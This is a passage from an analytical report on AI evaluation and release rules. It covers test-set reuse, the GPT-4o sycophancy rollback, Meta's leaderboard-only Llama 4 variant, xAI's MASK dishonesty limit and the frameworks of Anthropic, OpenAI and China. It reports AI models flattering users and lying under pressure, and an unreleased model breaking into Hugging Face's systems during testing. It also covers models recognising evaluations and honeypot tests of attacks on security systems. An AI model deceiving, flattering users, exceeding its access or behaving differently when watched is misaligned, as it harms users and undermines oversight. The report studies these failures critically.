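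The required improvement rises much more slowly than the risk falls. Under Sun and colleagues' approximation, if two versions give different results on 10% of 2,000 items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.0 in the later one. With 10,000 items, it rises from 1.2 to 2.7 points.

Returning only decisions would not be enough without these stricter tests. In the example with 20 useless changes, the developer could still use the "keep" and "reject" decisions to choose which ones to combine. Sun and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, for a broad class of rules, the threshold has to rise as the number of promotions grows.

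### What REUSE achieved in a test

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a tabular classification task, predicting forest type from measurements such as elevation and soil. A 7-billion-parameter language model proposed changes to a conventional machine-learning program over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They repeated the search with 30 random seeds for each of two test sizes. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each promoted change was a real improvement. The table gives the share of promotions that were false and the final accuracy gain on those examples, in percentage points.

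| Rule for promoting a change | False, 2,000 items | Gain, 2,000 items | False, 10,000 items | Gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 19.2% | 7.04 | 16.7% | 7.19 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 20.7% | 6.72 | 14.4% | 6.85 |
| 5% risk for each comparison | 2.1% | 6.45 | 1.2% | 7.23 |
| 5% risk split equally over 1,600 comparisons | 0% | 2.35 | 0% | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0% | 7.02 | 0% | 7.19 |

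REUSE made no false promotions, but promoting the highest-scoring candidate produced the same final accuracy. Most false promotions must have done little harm or been offset by later changes. The reused test set overstated the highest-score method's final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 with 10,000. An error of that size would change a release decision only for a model close to the threshold. Sun and colleagues also note that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

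Splitting the risk equally also prevented false promotions, although it doesn't guarantee this when candidates depend on earlier results. With 2,000 items it gained much less than REUSE, but the comparison isn't quite even because only REUSE let the proposer build up a draft on development data before submitting it. After about 20 rounds, REUSE's tests are stricter than the equal split's, so its larger gain is probably due in large part to those drafts.

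The forest data also had correct labels. With an LLM judge instead, REUSE would guarantee improvement only in the judge's score, so it could promote a version that merely pads its answers.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the test items secret from the people who improve the system. Engineers usually want to read the failed responses, because those show what to fix. Under REUSE, they would have to find and fix faults using development data alone. If a fault appeared only in the release test, they would learn that the system had been rejected but not why.

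## Three cases in which scores and behaviour diverged at release

The calculations so far assume that a developer tests the model it will release, tests for the behaviour that matters, and follows its own rule. At least one of these assumptions failed in releases by OpenAI, Meta and xAI in 2025 and 2026.

### GPT-4o and the missing sycophancy test

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

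OpenAI reports that, before release, the update generally did well on fixed datasets and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

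OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded to this behaviour by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

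OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. (The numbers are illustrative.) Suppose the total reward is

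(1 − w) · main signal + w · user feedback

and each extra unit of flattery lowers the main signal by 0.2 but raises user feedback by 0.6. The net effect of flattery on the reward is then 0.8w − 0.2, which is negative until w reaches 0.25. If three changes each add 0.1 to w, any one of them alone leaves flattery with a net penalty of 0.12. All three together give it a net reward of 0.04. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy goes from cutting the odds of the more flattering response by about 70% to raising them by about 50%. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen no sign of this.

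The A/B test was not an independent check, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If users preferred responses that agreed with them, that would have raised both the training reward and the test results.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't identify which part. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. The explanation is plausible, given that the Chatbot Arena votes Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied also favoured agreement with users' invalid claims. But OpenAI also suspects that memory made the problem worse in some cases.

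OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. The pledge did not specify a sycophancy score that would stop a release, so the decision still depends on judgement. OpenAI also did not report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how many good updates the new policy would delay.

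### Llama 4 Maverick and the version on the leaderboard

In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta trained the Llama 4 models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then direct preference optimisation. Meta entered a different version in Chatbot Arena and described it as "optimized for conversationality". That description doesn't specify what reward or data Meta used.

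The conversational version came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how people who tried the public model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard answers. LMArena then tested the public model, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News. Skila AI, a small news site, puts it in 32nd place.

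Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. The leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* notes that Meta mentioned the separate version in fine print. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but readers couldn't tell from the name alone that the result wouldn't apply to the public model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one.

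In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the prompts and answers behind the votes.

The fall in rank is strong evidence that the two versions differed in ways voters cared about, because the same leaderboard ranked both. It is weaker evidence that style alone was responsible, since further tuning can change how a model reasons or follows instructions as well as how friendly it sounds. The public model's lower rank also doesn't show that it was worse at coding or analysing documents, the tasks for which many developers would have downloaded it.

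Months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to found his own company and openly criticised Meta's AI operation, so he was not a neutral source, but his account is consistent with what Meta had already acknowledged about the leaderboard.

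Reporting scores from different versions on different tests can do more damage than choosing one lucky version. Suppose one version scores 90 on conversation and 60 on coding, and another scores 60 and 90. A developer who reports the better result on each test can advertise 90 on both, although neither version achieves that. A customer who requires 80 on both tests would accept the model and receive a version that fails one of them. More votes or a better judge wouldn't help, because each score could already be accurate for the version tested.

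### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, had an explicit numerical rule. In August 2025 xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that made a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a test called MASK a condition for deployment. A second limit required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework also named sycophancy as a behaviour to measure but set no limit for it.

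MASK has 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous, then asks for its belief in a separate, neutral conversation and compares the two answers. An answer counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

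A model that lies just under 50% of the time may also evade questions, refuse to answer, or have no consistent belief, so it is not necessarily honest the rest of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that the older Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions, answered honestly on 14%, and did neither on 23%. The post calls a limit of 50% far too high. It also argues that MASK has little to do with catastrophic risk, because the benchmark tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, rather than whether the model secretly pursues its own goals.

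The limit was also slightly above the score of Grok 4, which xAI was already selling. xAI had launched the model in July without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported at the time in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's first report on the model, dated the same day as the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 43%. xAI did not explain why it set the limit at 50%, so the closeness may be a coincidence, but the rule did not require the company to improve anything.

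The table lists the results xAI reported for successive models. The scoring changed over time, so only the first six rows are roughly comparable.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Original | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Original | Not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Original | 10% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Original | 13% |
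| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Original | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Original | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified, change not explained | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play not counted | 0.01% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | Obvious role-play not counted | 0.04% |

### Releases above the limit

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company released the model even though this was 22 points over the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

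xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives several reasons. xAI thought the high rate might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it concluded that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also considered the overall risk low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking.

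The rule had no exception for programming models or less capable ones, and xAI did not acknowledge in the card that the result broke it. The argument about intended use is also weaker than it sounds, because xAI noted in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and because a coding agent that misreports its work can do harm too. But a model that plays along as a zoo employee won't necessarily claim that a failed software test passed. An exception for coding might have been reasonable if xAI had written it into the rule beforehand and tested honesty in coding tasks.

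Grok 4 Fast followed in September. Developers could run it with reasoning, where the model works through a problem before answering, or without reasoning for faster replies. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) puts the dishonesty rate at 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so only the mode without reasoning exceeded the limit. Adding a short instruction to answer truthfully lowered the rates to 21% and 54%. xAI wrote in one part of the card that it had implemented this kind of instruction, but in another that the deployed system prompt did not include it. xAI recommended that developers who particularly needed truthful answers add the instruction themselves and keep reasoning on.

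Whether Grok 4 Fast met the limit therefore depended on its mode as well as its weights. A release rule needs to specify the prompt and settings used in testing, and these should be the ones users get by default.

### Grok 4.1 and the unrestricted measure

Both modes of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, passed by scoring below 50%, but the Thinking mode scored 49%. If its true rate had been exactly 50%, it would have scored 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. A rule based on a 95% confidence bound would have required a score of about 47% or lower, and the Thinking mode would have failed it.

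Sycophancy changed more, rising from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 in Thinking mode and 23% in non-thinking mode. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. xAI's earlier cards define the score as the average relative change in accuracy caused by such suggestions. Because the framework set no limit on sycophancy, it could roughly triple without affecting whether the model passed.

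xAI had used capable models such as Grok 4 as reward models for qualities that are hard to measure, including style and personality. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that users preferred the new model to its predecessor in 64.78% of comparisons during a two-week trial, and that it took the top two places on LMArena's leaderboard. The article suggests that the pursuit of emotional intelligence may have made the model too eager to please. The pattern resembles the GPT-4o update, with rising approval and a side effect that did not stop the release, but this time the company had measured the side effect.

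The evidence about the cause is still weak. xAI changed more than the personality reward between the two models, and a factual quiz differs from the warm conversations the new reward was meant to encourage. The system prompts also differed. xAI tested Grok 4 with instructions that had reduced its sycophancy, but tested Grok 4.1 with the production prompt and relied on training to reduce the behaviour. However, a later xAI test supports the view that the change was real. Grok 4.1 validated users' persistent delusions in 8% of scenarios, compared with 4% for Grok 4.

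xAI also wrote that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic had reduced both problems. The figures for both are higher than Grok 4's, so the comparison must be with something else, perhaps a version of Grok 4.1 without that training. The card doesn't include such a result, and readers can't tell how much the training helped.

The other numerical limit, one answer in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, was unclear in a different way, because xAI did not specify whether it applied when users tried to get around the safeguards. In the Grok 4.1 tests, the filter that screens incoming requests missed 3% of restricted biology questions, and 20% when testers added a prompt injection (text designed to manipulate the system). These figures show that a limit can be easy or hard to meet depending on an unstated condition, but they don't prove a breach, since the model might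 refuse a question that gets past the filter.

### Training against dishonesty with a judge

xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework that December. For Grok 4.20, released the following year, it also penalised bad behaviour directly during training. A language model judged how severe the behaviour was, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. It applied the penalty both in tasks designed to provoke the behaviour and across several ordinary training tasks.

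xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI called the new model significantly more honest and suggested better instruction-following as a possible reason. But it did not explain the modification, and the 43% is identical to Grok 4's score on the original test. If xAI reused the old figure, some or all of the improvement could come from the change in the test.

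The sycophancy results depend on the measure. On the quiz with misleading suggestions, the score fell from 7% to 4%. xAI now defined this score as the share of answers that changed, rather than the relative change in accuracy, but it again reported the same figure for Grok 4 as before. A second test used pairs of conversations based on real user prompts. For a question about UFO sightings, for example, the testers added a belief that aliens are real to one conversation and the opposite belief to the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model's responses differ substantially. It fell only from 36% to 35%, and a version of Grok 4.20 that runs several copies of the model together scored 38%.

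One explanation is that training taught the model to resist a wrong answer to a factual question without changing how it adapts its opinions to the user. The paired test is probably closer to ordinary use, but its score has no obvious ideal value, since some differences in response are reasonable when users hold different beliefs. A third measure, how often the model validated users' delusions, did improve, falling to 2%, and xAI credited its work against sycophancy. The penalty may well have helped, but a developer could call the training a success or a failure depending on which of the three measures it reported.

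### The limit disappears

The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped the MASK limit and the limit on restricted questions. xAI (2026) still required an acceptable level of risk before release, with a safety margin, and planned to keep measuring deception and sycophancy. But it set no score that a model had to meet, and it based the final decision partly on an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

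Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, by which time xAI was using the name SpaceXAI (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The model's dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified was 0.67%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that this version of the test no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The card describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

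The new scoring has a good rationale, since a model that answers as a zoo's marketing assistant may be following a fictional premise rather than trying to deceive anyone. But a grader now has to decide which answers are obvious role-play, and every genuine lie it wrongly excuses lowers the score. If it excused half of the genuine lies, the true rate would be about 1.3%, which is still low. Comparing models is a bigger problem, because xAI did not report Grok 4.5's score under the original rules or an older Grok's score under the new ones. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from better behaviour and how much from more lenient scoring.

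xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) puts the next model's rate at 1.90%, nearly three times as high as Grok 4.5's. If the test still has about 1,000 questions, this is a rise from roughly 7 lies to 19, which is more than chance would usually produce. The old limit of 50% would be useless on this scale, because Grok 4.5 could lie about 70 times as often and still pass. xAI corrected the MASK result when it revised the card five days after its original date, so even the published figure was not final at release.

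Grok 4.5 and 4.6 scored 0.01% and 0.04% for sycophancy on an internal test that again uses misleading suggestions. Scores this close to zero leave little room to detect further improvement. The behaviour sections of the two cards don't include the paired-conversation test, on which Grok 4.20 had barely changed. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* now lists a newer model, Grok 4.7.

### Different failures need different remedies

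Only the GPT-4o case clearly involves a proxy feature that raised both the training reward and a result used to approve the release. Grok 4.1 may be another example, but its sycophancy was visible before launch. For Llama 4, the main failure was that the leaderboard score came from a different model. Grok Code Fast 1's test result was a clear warning, which xAI chose to disregard. The model never passed, so this was not a false clearance.

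The statistical corrections for a faulty judge would not alone have changed any of these decisions. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test, and a usable one had existed since 2023. It also needed to decide beforehand how much weight to give the test, as xAI's experience with Grok 4.1 suggests. Meta and LMArena could have avoided the confusion by ranking only the version that developers could download. Checking that the tested model is the released one takes much less work than a new evaluation, and it would also help with less obvious mismatches. For example, xAI tested a "near-final" checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast, which was probably very similar to the released model but still slightly different.

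xAI's problem is harder to fix with better measurement. A stricter limit would have been more meaningful than 50%, but a company that releases a model at 71.9% under a limit of 50% might also release one at 30% under a limit of 20%. To prevent that, someone other than the team that wants to launch would need the authority to stop the release, or the company would have to state in advance who can grant exceptions and on what grounds.

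The cases also differ in how easily the developer could undo its decision. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within about a day because it ran the model on its own servers. Meta could correct the leaderboard but couldn't recall copies of Maverick that people had downloaded. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has more reason to resolve doubts before release.

These three cases don't show how often models score well but behave badly, because they attracted attention when something went wrong or a company published an unfavourable number. Updates that passed their tests and behaved well received much less scrutiny, and a similar failure is harder to detect when a developer reports no honesty or sycophancy scores.

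## Release rules in use, and the case for and against fixed scores

xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, which made its policy more like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies describe dangerous capabilities in words, test whether a new model might have them, and leave the decision to people. China's national standard for AI services, by contrast, sets pass marks.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

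Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used if-then rules. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to bring in stricter safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI, the biggest change is that Anthropic removed language implying it would pause development and release if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

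Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do. It has to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include classifiers that block dangerous content. Stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it chose to proceed.

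No test score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, for example, if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

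A model would have crossed the earlier research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the more demanding one. Outsiders can't tell from these events whether Anthropic corrected a badly chosen threshold or moved one that a model was about to cross. Opus 4.6 still got some of the scrutiny that crossing the old threshold would have required, because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

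### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and Critical ones also require them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

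In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company said its older framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Scores have a limited role in the new framework. Before release, OpenAI runs tests that measure "proxies" for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers evidence from experts and outside testers before making a "holistic judgment".

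In the same document, its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without quantifying them. Its example is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out. It also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools or prompts may reveal more. An unquantified margin is harder for outsiders to check than a confidence bound, which anyone can recalculate from the sample size and the results.

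Google DeepMind also adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the original, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI applied its "cannot rule out" rule in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra if that work didn't meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown. So a rule written in advance seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour before the company had proof of danger.

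It is less clear how strictly OpenAI followed the rule. For Critical capabilities, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra work that met the new security requirements continued, but OpenAI was responsible for judging whether those requirements were adequate.

### China's pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard covers AI services offered to the public and supports the official process for registering them. At least 90% of a service's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and violations of privacy. An appendix describes how to test this:

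| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Safe content, checked automatically | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The automatic check can use keywords, classification models or other technical means. The standard defines a classification model as a machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories, which seems broad enough to include an LLM judge. Only the 90% requirement is in the main text; the sample sizes and refusal rates are in the appendix, which is "for reference".

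Requiring both a human and an automatic check helps protect against a faulty judge. Suppose 16% of a service's answers are unacceptable and the classifier misses half of them. The service would pass the automatic check with 92% but fail the human check, because careful graders would give it 84%. The two refusal tests also work well together, because a service that passed the first by refusing everything would fail the second.

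However, the 90% rule averages over very different risks. The standard requires only 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on each of three political or discrimination risks, a service could give unacceptable answers to all 150 and still score about 92.5% if it did well on everything else. Some of those failures might show up in the refusal test.

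Developers may also tune their models to the questions. The Standardization Administration of China suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to optimise the model, and then testing the model again. It does not require this bank to be separate from the one used in the assessment. Monthly updates to the assessment bank should reduce the problem, as long as developers don't train on the new questions too.

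Companies that offer such services, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, so the pass mark isn't fully independent of the companies it applies to. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the text, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the intense competition in China's AI industry.

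### Why capability scores mislead in both directions

A capability trigger can fail because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its capability tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling or letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low.

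Allowing more attempts per exercise can raise a model's score considerably. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each exercise in a set of cyberattacks, and extra safeguards apply above a score of 20%. With one attempt per exercise, the model scores about 10% and stays below the threshold. With ten independent attempts, it completes about 65% of the exercises. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked would keep trying, so the 65% figure is more relevant.

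Underestimating a model can cause harm during testing, before a release threshold applies. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

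High scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either, because a model that knows biology can't necessarily help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

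A test that was useful while models failed it can lose its value once they pass, because it can't tell passing models apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would pass a quick biology test 99% of the time, and a model that merely knows a lot would pass 90% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a fail lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 9%, but a pass raises it only to 52%.

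In cybersecurity, testers can sometimes get out of this zone by asking for a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level. A working attack on a hardened system is much more direct evidence than a benchmark score, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

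Models now often recognise tests, which limits what a clean score can show. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't mean it behaved differently. But suppose a model breaks no rules in 1,000 tests and suspects a test in 960 of them. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate in ordinary use is 0.3% if all the results carry over, but 7.2% if only the other 40 do. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's result in OpenAI's "honeypot" tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Astra never attempted an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of the tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also covers a simulation of deployment based on internal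 traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use.

### The dispute over fixed rules

People who favour fixed scores argue that a number set in advance leaves a company less room for excuses when it wants to launch, and lets outsiders check whether it kept its word. The xAI case supports the second point better than the first, because anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit, but xAI released it anyway.

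Anthropic's experience with binding requirements is more encouraging, although the requirements were not scores. The company says its original policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, because staff had to treat them as conditions for launching a model. It introduced the stricter biological protections in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

Without a firm rule, a developer can more easily relax its standards as its models improve. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the time, described the new structure as more sensible. But it objected that OpenAI did not specify how sure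 it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The case for overall judgement starts with the weaknesses of scores. A model can raise its score through a proxy feature such as length. A fixed score can also become obsolete quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't measure any further improvement, and a pass mark on it would now do little to distinguish between two strong models. Scores also don't cover behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

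OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its framework was out of date, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. By then, OpenAI had already introduced closer monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. That is a substantial increase, and a rule based on release scores would not have required it during training.

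A release rule needs a trigger, which may be a score or a description, and a consequence, such as a pause. Critics of the 2026 changes mostly objected to the weaker consequence rather than the role of scores. Anthropic's triggers already depended partly on judgement before version 3.0.

Williams and Freund initially had a negative view of version 3.0 because it dropped the pause commitment, which they argue makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Anthropic probably wouldn't get the same reaction if it acknowledged an unacceptably high risk in a Risk Report but still justified release. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

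Anthropic's main reply is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer, because less careful developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund think this problem is real. They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the commitment was binding, which makes its new promises harder to trust.

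The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive is most harmful when the threshold is vague and the company decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic dealt with the problem by making the consequence less severe. Another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

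Williams and Freund came to a more positive view, mainly because Risk Reports cover some internal models and explain each decision. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. That is a good argument against unrealistic promises, but not against modest ones a company could keep. They suggest some themselves, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

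They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. Outside access makes a company's claims easier to check, but doesn't necessarily let the assessors stop a release.

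### Combining scores with other checks

Fixed scores and judgement can compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. A developer could keep a numerical limit and add a judge that it never uses in training, human labels on the final model's responses, a report on features it did not try to change, and a veto for expert testers. The evidence for these additions is mostly indirect.

If a judge is kept out of training, the developer can't use it as a source of reward, and it may be the best source available. The preference leakage experiments suggest that the judge should come from a different model family if possible. It also needs its own instructions, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its verdict on the medical policy once it stopped using the training rubric. Having the judge return only pass or fail decisions would help keep it independent over many rounds.

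Human labels are worth the money when a decision is close. The estimate by Yang, Hu and colleagues implies that 500 ordinary labels would cost about $1,250 to $1,900. If an oncologist charged $500 an hour and spent six minutes on each response, 500 labels would cost $25,000. The best argument for labelling the final model's own responses is Fiedler's finding that a correction shared between two models can increase the error.

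A report on other features would have helped in the length penalty experiment, where MMLU alone did not reveal the damage. Such tests can be cheap to run, but adding more of them produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent checks on unchanged features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatically block the release. The developer also needs to decide beforehand how large a change requires action, which xAI had not done for sycophancy.

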